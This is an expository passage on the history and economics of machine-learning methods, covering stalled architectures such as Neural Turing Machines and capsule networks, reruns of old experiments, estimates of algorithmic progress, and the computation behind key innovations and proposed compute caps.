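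In the copying task, a network receives a series of random patterns and has to repeat them. *Survey of reasoning using Neural networks* (2017) describes a machine that was trained on series of up to 20 patterns and could still copy series of 100, while an LSTM quickly failed beyond 20. A person who understands copying can also copy a longer list, so this was evidence that the machine had learned something like a procedure. It also beat the LSTM on the other tasks, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015).

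*Neural Turing Machines* (2016), a later report on the copying tasks, notes that the Neural Turing Machine was hard to train and did not scale well. Each step depends on what the previous step wrote and involves every row of the memory. If the memory has one row per item, a series of *n* items takes *n* steps that each involve *n* rows, so the total work grows with *n*², as it does in a transformer. But a transformer can compare all the items at once during training, while the Neural Turing Machine has to take its steps in order, which leaves most of a graphics chip idle.

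Other researchers struggled to reproduce DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine. DeepMind released no code with the paper, and many outside versions learned slowly or broke down in training. Almost four years later, *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) described a version that worked on three of the five original tasks. Its success depended heavily on the memory's initial values.

Memory networks, developed at Facebook in the same years, avoided some of these problems. A typical one stores each sentence of a short story as a separate list of numbers, so it does not have to read the story one word at a time. It then uses attention repeatedly to find the sentences it needs to answer a question. Vaswani and colleagues note that such networks did well at answering questions in simple language and at predicting text. But the best-known tests used artificial stories with tiny vocabularies, and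 the networks only had to produce a single answer, whereas translation requires a whole sentence.

### Translating with convolution

DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S were much closer rivals of the transformer. Both replaced recurrence with convolution, so they could also process all the words of a training sentence at once. But they needed more layers to connect distant words. If each filter covers three words, every layer of a ConvS2S-style stack extends the range by two words, so it takes 20 layers to connect two words that are 40 places apart. ByteNet doubles the spacing between the words a filter covers from one layer to the next, so it needs only five layers, while self-attention needs one.

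ByteNet scored 23.8 BLEU on English-to-German translation, slightly below Google's recurrent GNMT. ConvS2S beat GNMT, but a month later the large transformer outscored ConvS2S on both German and French.

ConvS2S is the most informative of the stalled approaches because it shared many of the transformer's advantages. It suited graphics chips, was trained on the same public translations and tested on the same benchmark, and had public code and the backing of a large company. The transformer's lead over it is therefore hard to explain except by the design and its tuning, although nobody had yet compared the two with everything else held equal.

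### Capsule networks

Hinton had long objected to pooling because it discards the exact positions of an object's parts. In pooling, a convolutional network keeps only the strongest response in each neighborhood. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) proposed an alternative. A capsule is a small group of neurons whose output is a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the probability that a certain object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as angle and thickness.

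Each capsule for a part predicts the output of every capsule for a whole object. If several of these capsules make similar predictions for the digit 4, the network strengthens their connections to the "4" capsule and weakens their connections to the others. It repeats this routing three times for each image.

The capsule network had an error of 0.25% on MNIST, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with about four times as many parameters. It was also better at separating two overlapping digits. On CIFAR-10, however, averaging seven capsule networks gave an error of 10.6%, hardly better than the 11% that Krizhevsky had reached with one network by 2012. The three researchers suspected that varied backgrounds were part of the problem, because capsules tend to model everything in an image.

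Larger images were difficult because of the memory and computation required. The digit network had 1,152 part capsules, each predicting 16 numbers for each of ten digits, or 184,320 numbers per image. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the same layer would produce 18.4 million numbers per image. For a batch of 128 images at four bytes per number, they would take up 9.4 gigabytes, and the chip would have to read all of it again in every round of routing.

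Standard software also made capsule networks hard to run efficiently. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described working with a later kind of capsule network. The calculation ran reasonably well on an ordinary processor, but they could not express it efficiently for graphics chips or Google's own AI chips with the existing libraries. Those libraries had fast routines for standard convolutions and large matrix multiplications, but not for many small matrix multiplications in an unusual arrangement.

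### Testing the explanations

The table compares these cases with the two famous successes.

| Approach | Ran efficiently on affordable chips | Main test | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yes | ImageNet | yes |
| Transformer | yes | translation contest | yes |
| ConvS2S | yes | translation contest | yes |
| Google's 2012 network | only after Coates's changes | ImageNet | no |
| Neural Turing Machine | no | artificial tasks | not from DeepMind |
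| Capsule networks | no | digits and small photographs | yes |

Unlike most of the stalled approaches, the successful ones suited the available hardware. But so did ConvS2S and the 11-billion-weight network that did worse than a smaller one, so suiting the hardware looks more like a requirement than a sufficient cause. The same is true of having a shared benchmark. Winning on ImageNet or in translation made other researchers pay attention, while a perfect score at copying random patterns did not show an improvement over any system they were already using.

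The amount of data only partly explains why these approaches stalled. Google's network had millions of labeled images, many more than the 1.2 million in AlexNet's contest, in addition to its 10 million video frames. The supply of labels did determine whether layer-by-layer pre-training lasted, so whether the data suited the method mattered more than the amount.

Public code probably speeds up adoption, but capsule networks had it and still stalled. Persistence explains the least, because Hinton worked on capsules for years and DeepMind followed the Neural Turing Machine with a more elaborate version in 2016, yet neither approach caught on. These causes are hard to separate, because a method that runs fast attracts users, who write better software for it and test it on more problems.

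### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave the hardware explanation its best-known form in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks were held back for decades, until chips designed for games happened to suit them. She cited capsule networks as a later idea at risk of being held back in the same way, and warned that increasingly specialized AI chips would make it more expensive to try anything unusual.

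The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a different conclusion from the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their programs, but that these programs eventually lose to search and learning, general methods that can use more computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech and vision. Krizhevsky's group had made a similar claim in their 2017 reprint: "With enough computation and enough data, learning beats programming for complicated tasks".

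Sutton and Hooker agree that computation matters a great deal, but they disagree about whether the winning methods deserved to win. Sutton treats computation as a single resource that keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it will win in the end. Hooker's argument implies that computation is not a single resource, because a chip that multiplies large matrices quickly speeds up transformers but leaves capsules slow. A method's ability to use more computation therefore depends partly on which chips companies have built.

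The cases above support Hooker on this point, but they don't show that capsules would have won on other chips. They also limit how far Sutton's lesson applies. The Google network was a more general learner than AlexNet because it made fewer assumptions about images, and it used far more machines. It still lost to AlexNet, whose shared weights build in human knowledge about images. In his essay, Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few assumptions worth keeping but gives no rule for recognizing such assumptions in advance.

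### State-space models and lock-in

After 2017, software, chips and researchers' habits all adapted to the transformer, so its continued dominance could reflect lock-in instead of merit. State-space models offer a test. Like a recurrent network, a state-space model keeps a running summary *h* of fixed size and updates it with each new item *x*. In the simplest case, with *a* and *b* as weights:

h₁ = a·h₀ + b·x₁

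h₂ = a·h₁ + b·x₂ = a²·h₀ + a·b·x₁ + b·x₂

Because the update is linear, a chip can work out the contributions of different stretches of text at the same time and then add them up, which an LSTM's non-linear updates don't allow. Doubling the length of a text doubles the work in these models but quadruples the number of comparisons in self-attention. Albert Gu and Tri Dao made such models competitive for language with Mamba (2023), in which the weights of the update depend on the current input. They redesigned it in 2024 so that most of the work became matrix multiplication, another example of existing chips shaping a new design.

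In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared state-space models with a transformer, all with 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy from the text, such as looking up a number in a long phone book. A state-space model compresses what it has read into a summary of fixed size, which can't keep every detail, while attention can return to the original words. A hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

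Companies have since built large models this way. Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) replaced about 92% of the attention layers with Mamba layers and produced text up to three times as fast as similar transformers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026) use a related fixed-memory layer in three of every four layers. The Chinese company MiniMax released a large hybrid in early 2025 but returned to full attention for its M2 model that October, because the hybrids it tested fell behind on multi-step reasoning. MiniMax also complained that the software for the newer layers was less mature, so its decision was partly a result of lock-in.

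Attention seems to have survived because it is useful. Designers who were free to remove it have kept some of it for exact recall. But the hybrids suggest that much of the attention in models that use it in every layer was unnecessary, and that researchers kept it for years partly because the transformer already worked and everyone had the tools for it.

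## Rerunning old experiments to find what mattered

Between the digit-recognition networks of 1989 and AlexNet in 2012, chips became faster, datasets grew and training methods improved simultaneously, so the history alone isn't enough to separate their effects. Rerunning the old experiments today can separate these effects, though the researchers who do so already know which changes turned out to work.

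### The 1989 digit network on a laptop

Andrej Karpathy repeated LeCun's ZIP-code experiment for a 2022 blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. He kept the network's size and the 23 passes through 7,291 training images. The original training took three days, while his took about 90 seconds on a MacBook Air's processor, making it about 3,000 times faster. An A100, an Nvidia data-center chip, was slower than the laptop because the program trained on one small image at a time. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapted his work into exercises for students.

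Karpathy could not reproduce the 1989 experiment exactly. The original digits appear to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels. The 1989 paper only partly describes the connections and starting weights, so he had to guess some of them. His version misclassified 4.09% of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 5.0% in 1989. He then made a series of changes, keeping each one as he added the next.

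| Change | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 1989 method) | 23 | 4.09% |
| Error measure designed for choosing among categories | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of the adjustments to each weight | 23 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 1.59% |

The changes cut the number of mistakes from 82 to 32 without making the network larger. Shifting the images helped most. The new error measure let the network fit every training digit but made it slightly worse on new ones, so memorization was the main problem by then. Karpathy found that extra passes or ReLUs made little difference on their own. He reported no results on a separate validation set, so some of the improvement may come from tuning to the test digits.

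He also tried a larger training set, with the old methods and with the new ones.

| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Newer methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

More data reduced the old method's error by 1.35 points, but the newer methods' error by only 0.34 points. That is about seven fewer misread digits, which could be luck. Shifts and dropout prevent memorization, as do additional images, so using either reduces the benefit of adding the other.

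Both improvements would have needed far more computer time in 1989. Karpathy estimated that the newer methods would have lengthened training from three days to almost 12. A hundred passes through the larger training set of 50,000 images would have meant processing 5 million images, 30 times as many as in the original run, and would have taken the 1989 workstation about three months. LeCun's group could have done one 12-day run, but finding good settings takes many runs, and Karpathy could do each of his in minutes.

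### Neural networks on 1970s minicomputers

Hobbyists have done the opposite experiment, running modern methods on old machines. *ATTN/11*, by Damien Boureille (dbrll online), is a transformer for the PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. It has one layer, one attention head, no feed-forward network and 1,216 parameters, and it learns to reverse a row of eight digits. The task suits attention because position alone determines which input digit each output copies.

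Boureille's first version, written in Fortran, would have taken an estimated six and a half hours to train. Choosing a separate learning rate for each part of the network reduced that to two and a half hours. He then rewrote the program in assembly language, using whole-number arithmetic and looking up softmax's exponentials in a stored table. Together, these software changes cut training to five and a half minutes on his PDP-11/34A, about 70 times faster than the first version, and the final program reversed all ten test rows correctly.

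Dave Plummer, a retired Windows developer, trained the same program in about three and a half minutes on a PDP-11/44 from 1979, according to Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11*. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) adds that Boureille also trained it on a 1960s IBM computer, though he only estimates how long that took, possibly a whole week. Another programmer's transformer, with about 25,000 parameters, takes about a minute to produce each token on a Commodore 64 home computer, according to Feedbagel's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*.

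These projects show that the basic calculations did not need modern chips. Boureille's earlier program, Xortran, uses backpropagation to learn exclusive-or, and he wrote it for the PDP-11/20 of 1970 and the IBM 1130 of 1965. The IBM machine came out four years before *Perceptrons* and two decades before backpropagation became popular, so researchers in the 1960s had enough computing power for small problems but lacked the method.

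Useful problems would have taken much longer. Judging by the sizes of its layers, Boureille's transformer needs about 57,000 operations for each training step, and his machine completes roughly one step per second. At that speed, training the 1989 digit network would take about 12 days, if the images could be stored, and the basic translation model of 2017 would take about 1.7 million years. Boureille also knew in advance that the design would work, and he tested his arithmetic on a modern computer first. A researcher in the 1970s would have had to find the design among many that failed, with hours of computing for each attempt.

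A more systematic test comes from outside neural networks. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) studied programs that search for true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. They ran programs from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the two combinations solved about the same number of problems. Better methods and better hardware had therefore contributed about equally over those twenty years.

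### Measuring a better method in units of computation

Researchers often express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a given error rate and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured such gains by training newer image networks until they matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, reaching that accuracy took 44 times less computation than in 2012.

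The usual measure of a language model's error is its loss. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one-half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 in 200 gives 5.3. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The part above this minimum is the reducible loss, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for how it falls as computation, data or parameters grow.

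Ho and colleagues used a scaling law to estimate how quickly methods had improved. They collected published results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which the loss depends on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the year. In this formula, each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the parameters and the data by fixed factors. The best fit implied that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

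From 2014 to 2023, that adds up to about a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation, since nothing in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. Newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better methods and greater size in a statistical fit. Computation grew about a million-fold over the same years, and they concluded that it had contributed more than better methods had.

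### Looking for the 22,000

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and modern components, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
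|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step | Rescaling them after each step | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary position signals, which encode the distance between tokens | Sine waves | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Simpler rescaling (RMSNorm) | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

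None of these changes doubles efficiency on its own, and multiplying their gains together overstates their combined effect. Gundlach's group built a "retro" transformer close to the 2017 design by reversing four of the changes at once. Multiplying the separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Modern components work well together, so putting one old part into a modern network does more damage than the same part did in networks of its time. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

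At this small scale, the modern transformer had a gain of 7.9 over an LSTM. For inventions it had not tested, the group used estimates from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network to process each token), 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, the four gains come to about 76, far below 22,000.

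The group found most of the missing gain when it trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's lead grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the amount of computation rose roughly a hundredfold. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

### Why a gain can grow with scale

Suppose that an old method trained with computation C has a reducible loss of a × C^(−α), and that a new method has b × C^(−β). The exponents α and β say how steeply the loss falls. To find the computation C′ at which the new method matches the old one, set the two losses equal and solve:

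a × C^(−α) = b × C′^(−β)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

gain = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the last power is C⁰ = 1, so the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing as long as the formulas hold. With α/β = 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a million-fold increase in computation multiplies it by 10^1.2, or about 15.8. A 3-fold gain would then become about 47-fold.

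Each method's results form a falling straight line on a graph with both axes in powers of ten, and the gain is the horizontal distance between the lines. That distance is constant if the lines are parallel but grows if their slopes differ, even though neither method has changed.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so ten times more computation cuts the LSTM's reducible loss by 14% and the transformer's by 19%. This small difference adds up as computation grows. The ratio of the exponents is 0.72, so a hundredfold rise in computation multiplies the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM by 100^0.28, or 3.6, close to the growth from 7.9 to 29 that the group found. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the steeper slope came with the 2017 design rather than later refinements.

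The same lines cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would do better. This is far outside the range of the experiments, but other evidence supports it. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found LSTMs more efficient than transformers for small speech models. Karpathy tried a tiny image transformer on his digits, with about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, and it could not match the convolutional design. A group with little enough compute could thus have tested the transformer fairly and rejected it.

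Another invention whose effect grew with scale was a better rule for dividing a computing budget between parameters and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula that recommended 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text for a budget ten times as large. The Chinchilla study of 2022, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that a more even division worked better, and its fitted formula gives factors of 2.8 and 3.5. The two formulas lead to similar results for models of moderate size, but the difference grows with the budget.

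At the largest budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach's group estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, 3.7-fold from the new division of the budget, and 2.6-fold from all the changes whose effect doesn't depend on scale. The combined gain is 3,360-fold, smaller than the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the transformer accounts for 72% of the combined gain.

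Much of the progress therefore depended on growing compute budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with the group's first, somewhat higher figures. From 2017 to 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold for models at the largest budgets, but it would have been only 155-fold for models that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

### How reliable the slopes are

Gundlach's group trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters and LSTMs with at most 20.5 million, while the basic transformer of 2017 had 65 million. The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 100,000 times that of the group's largest runs, so small errors in the slope can change the result greatly. When the group reduced or increased the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The paper's first version gave a total of 6,930, about twice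 the revised figure.

The fitted lines match the group's own runs almost perfectly, but a close fit is a weak test of a forecast. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it extrapolates, not only by how well it fits. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) points out that real curves sometimes bend. The true gain would be higher than the estimate if the LSTM's curve flattened at larger sizes, and lower if the transformer's did.

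There is also a theoretical objection. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reviews theories in which a model learns common patterns before rare ones, so the loss falls at a rate set by how often patterns occur in the data. In some of these theories, the network's design has no effect on the slope. Several experiments seem to support this. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found the same slope for LSTMs and another recurrent design, and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference among several translation networks, including an LSTM-transformer hybrid.

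These experiments are less of a problem for Gundlach's group than they appear, because they measured how the loss falls with more data, not with more computation, and neither compared a pure LSTM with a pure transformer. Droppo and Elibol made that comparison on speech and found a steeper slope for the transformer. *Coupled Scaling* cites two further studies in which the design mattered, one on language models and one on networks that calculate the forces between atoms. A difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers is therefore plausible, but its size is much less certain than its direction.

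Some of the remaining factor of 6.5 may come from inventions that the group counted as independent of scale. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs that found gains by factors of 7 and 20, growing with computation, whereas Gundlach's group assumed a constant factor of 2. The 22,000 estimate may also be too high. Whitfill (2025) argues that the best methods and the largest budgets tend to appear in the same models, and that correcting for this could make the estimate about ten times smaller.

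### Other estimates of the transformer's gain

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had already suggested that the transformer's advantage depends on scale. They compared the training compute figures in the 2017 paper rather than rerunning the transformer against an LSTM. The table lists their estimate with the others. Hernandez and Brown compared the transformer with a recurrent translation network from 2014.

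| Source | Basis | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to published models | 7.2× (range 3.3× to 45.7×) |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Training costs in the 2017 paper | 20× to 50× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Computation needed to match the 2014 network | 61× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reruns at small scale | 7.9× to 29× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same trend at 2017 budgets | about 77× |

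Ho's figure is low partly because the group's formula gave transformers and older networks the same exponents, so it could hardly have detected a gain that grows with scale. Sanderson's figure is probably too high as a measure of the design, because both of its comparisons were with ensembles, which took several times as much compute to train as one network. Compared with a single ConvS2S network, the transformer reduced training compute for German only about threefold.

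Sanderson's group ran experiments on later changes to the transformer, using models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position signals | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus a faster attention program | 3.48× | 1.80× |
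| Attention heads that share keys and values | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Attention to only some of the earlier tokens | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues classified the first two changes as independent of scale and the last two as dependent on it. The last two looked better in the larger model, but the gains from the first two shrank and the combined gain almost halved, so it is doubtful that the first two are independent of scale. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

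The published figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. The last two changes both ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the group's own definition means a gain of at least 1. With attention to only some tokens, the loss was 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the unmodified model. If the losses are right, this change hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one, which would be stronger evidence that the effect depends on scale than the gains in the table.

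### Whether the LSTM got a fair chance

Each of these comparisons depends on how well the old method was trained. Researchers have spent years learning to train transformers well, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how to scale up LSTMs. They used a recipe that Gábor Melis and colleagues had published in 2017. In one test, removing the recipe's dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Melis's group had tuned its settings for much smaller collections of text, where memorization was a greater danger.

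Gundlach's group also tuned the learning rate for each kind of network separately and tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size tested. That makes one layer a fair choice for small models, but doesn't show that it would remain the best for large ones. Backpropagation reached back only 32 tokens in the LSTM, while the transformer could use up to 128. But texts this short also understate the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks, which tends to grow with the length of the text. The group acknowledged that thorough tuning at every size might reduce the LSTM's disadvantage or even change its slope.

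The result of comparing two training methods can depend on the settings used. For years researchers considered plain gradient descent much worse than Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, for training transformers. Srećković and colleagues (2025) then found that most of the difference disappeared with small batches and high momentum.

The LSTMs in the Wikipedia and GPT-1 experiments of 2018 were also too small for a fair test, but a redesigned LSTM can now compete with transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modernized version whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, reaches a lower loss than a transformer for the same training computation. Its advantage increases with longer texts. This is evidence against the idea that recurrence itself was a dead end, but it doesn't show that better tuning would have made the LSTM of 2017 competitive, since xLSTM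 is a new design based on years of later research.

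## How much computation the founding experiments used

AlexNet, attention and the transformer all took little computation compared with the systems built on them, but three famous cases can't show whether useful ideas usually start with so little. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computation used to develop 36 innovations behind two leading language models: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

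### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett read the developers' descriptions of the two models and their predecessors and listed the pre-training methods they had used. For each method, he read the original paper, estimated the total FLOP needed to train all the models in it, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. This procedure selects methods by use rather than fame, but it still includes only methods that succeeded.

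The table gives some of his estimates. The last column divides the operations by the hardware's speed.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Hardware (trillion FLOP/s) | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into pieces | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 | 4.6 days |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 5.5 days |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 | 10.6 days |
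| ZeRO, which divides a model's training state among many chips | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 | not applicable |
| FlashAttention, a faster program for attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 2.8 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | not known | not known |
| FP8-LM, which trains with 8-bit numbers | 2023 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 15,824 | 79 days |

The transformer's total covers all the models in the 2017 paper, including the variants. The team's eight-chip machine could do 84.8 trillion operations per second:

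4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (84.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 472,000 seconds, or about five and a half days

The real experiments took longer, about 13 days for the variants and the two German models, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Eight of these do a mathematically identical calculation more efficiently, so a few training steps are enough to test them, without training a whole model to check whether accuracy suffers. Those few steps may still need a lot of hardware. One method for dividing training among chips used hardware with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

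For the other 27, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.86 to 3.38. Computation per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on the experiments behind each innovation roughly doubled every year. The speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year, almost as fast as the number of operations, so researchers seem to have run larger machines for about the same length of time, although the ranges are too wide to be sure.

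The computation used in the largest training runs grew even faster. Sevilla and colleagues' six-month doubling time means a fourfold increase per year, so the typical experiment came to use more computation but a smaller fraction of what the leading models of its day used.

Barnett suggested comparing the computation each innovation required with its benefit. Five of the innovations he studied also appear in the reruns by Gundlach's group, so a rough comparison is possible.

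| Innovation | FLOP in the original paper | Efficiency gain in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.67× |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 7.9× to 29× |
| Rotary position signals | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.44× |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.09× |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.17× |

The experiments that used more computation did not produce larger gains, but there were only five cases. Part of AdamW's gain is also due to its predecessor, Adam, because the reruns compared AdamW with plain gradient descent.

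### Why these totals are too low

Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each method. He left out failed runs, early trials, the research each paper built on, and later tests on larger models. The transformer's total, for instance, excludes most of the team's tuning runs.

Later tests of a method can use more computation than the original experiments. For example, a 2022 paper introduced a way to train models to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage. Its experiments used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP in 2024 to check that the method worked for its own models.

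Researchers therefore used at least as much computation as these totals, but they may have needed less than the totals. A group with less computing power might have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner.

Nobody knows how much computation the unreported runs used, but the transformer would remain a small experiment by later standards even if they were extensive. If they used ten times as many operations as the reported runs, the combined total would be 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take the same machine about two months at its rated speed.

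### What a limit on computation would have stopped

Some proposals for slowing AI development would cap the number of operations a developer may use, or the speed of the hardware it may own. Barnett calculated how many of the 36 innovations would have fit within such caps. About half would have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to dramatically slow the improvement of methods, and that US controls on chip exports were unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

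His full list suggests that combining caps would have been more restrictive. Eighteen of the 36 innovations used less than 10²¹ FLOP, but these include the nine with negligible totals, several of which needed large clusters. Only ten or eleven clearly fit within both a cap of 10²¹ FLOP and a cap of eight H100s.

The hardware result is also less certain than the operations result, because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 innovations. Of the 13 without them, 12 used more than 10²¹ FLOP, so they probably ran on large machines. However, researchers under a hardware cap could still run a large experiment by taking longer. Eight H100s, for example, could do the arithmetic for the Chinchilla study in about five months at their rated speed.

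Barnett names several other limits to his survey. It covers only models whose developers published the details, so it misses methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. It also leaves out training after pre-training. Developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations he listed for its model. Researchers under a real cap would also change their behavior, perhaps by looking for ideas that take less computation to test.

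If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Among innovations that use more than a negligible amount of computation, the median will need 10²⁴ FLOP, 25,000 times the transformer paper's total. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Those caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train the leading models of 2025.

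More recent proposals would limit a model's performance instead of its computation. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, and wait to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models better. A better training method lowers the loss without using more computation, so it would bring a model closer to this kind of limit but not to a cap on FLOP. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

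### Whether computation now holds research back

Barnett's survey ends in 2024, before AI systems did much research themselves. If they can supply almost unlimited labor, progress may depend on how many experiments the available chips can run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far additional labor can make up for a shortage of computation. They used a standard formula from economics, given here with equal weights for computation K and labor L:

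research effort = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows what happens to research effort when labor increases and computation stays the same.

| σ | Ten times the labor | A hundred times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |

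Below 1, extra labor soon stops helping. With σ at 0.5, even a million times the labor could not quite double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computation, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that labor and computation can easily replace each other.

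They then measured computation by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

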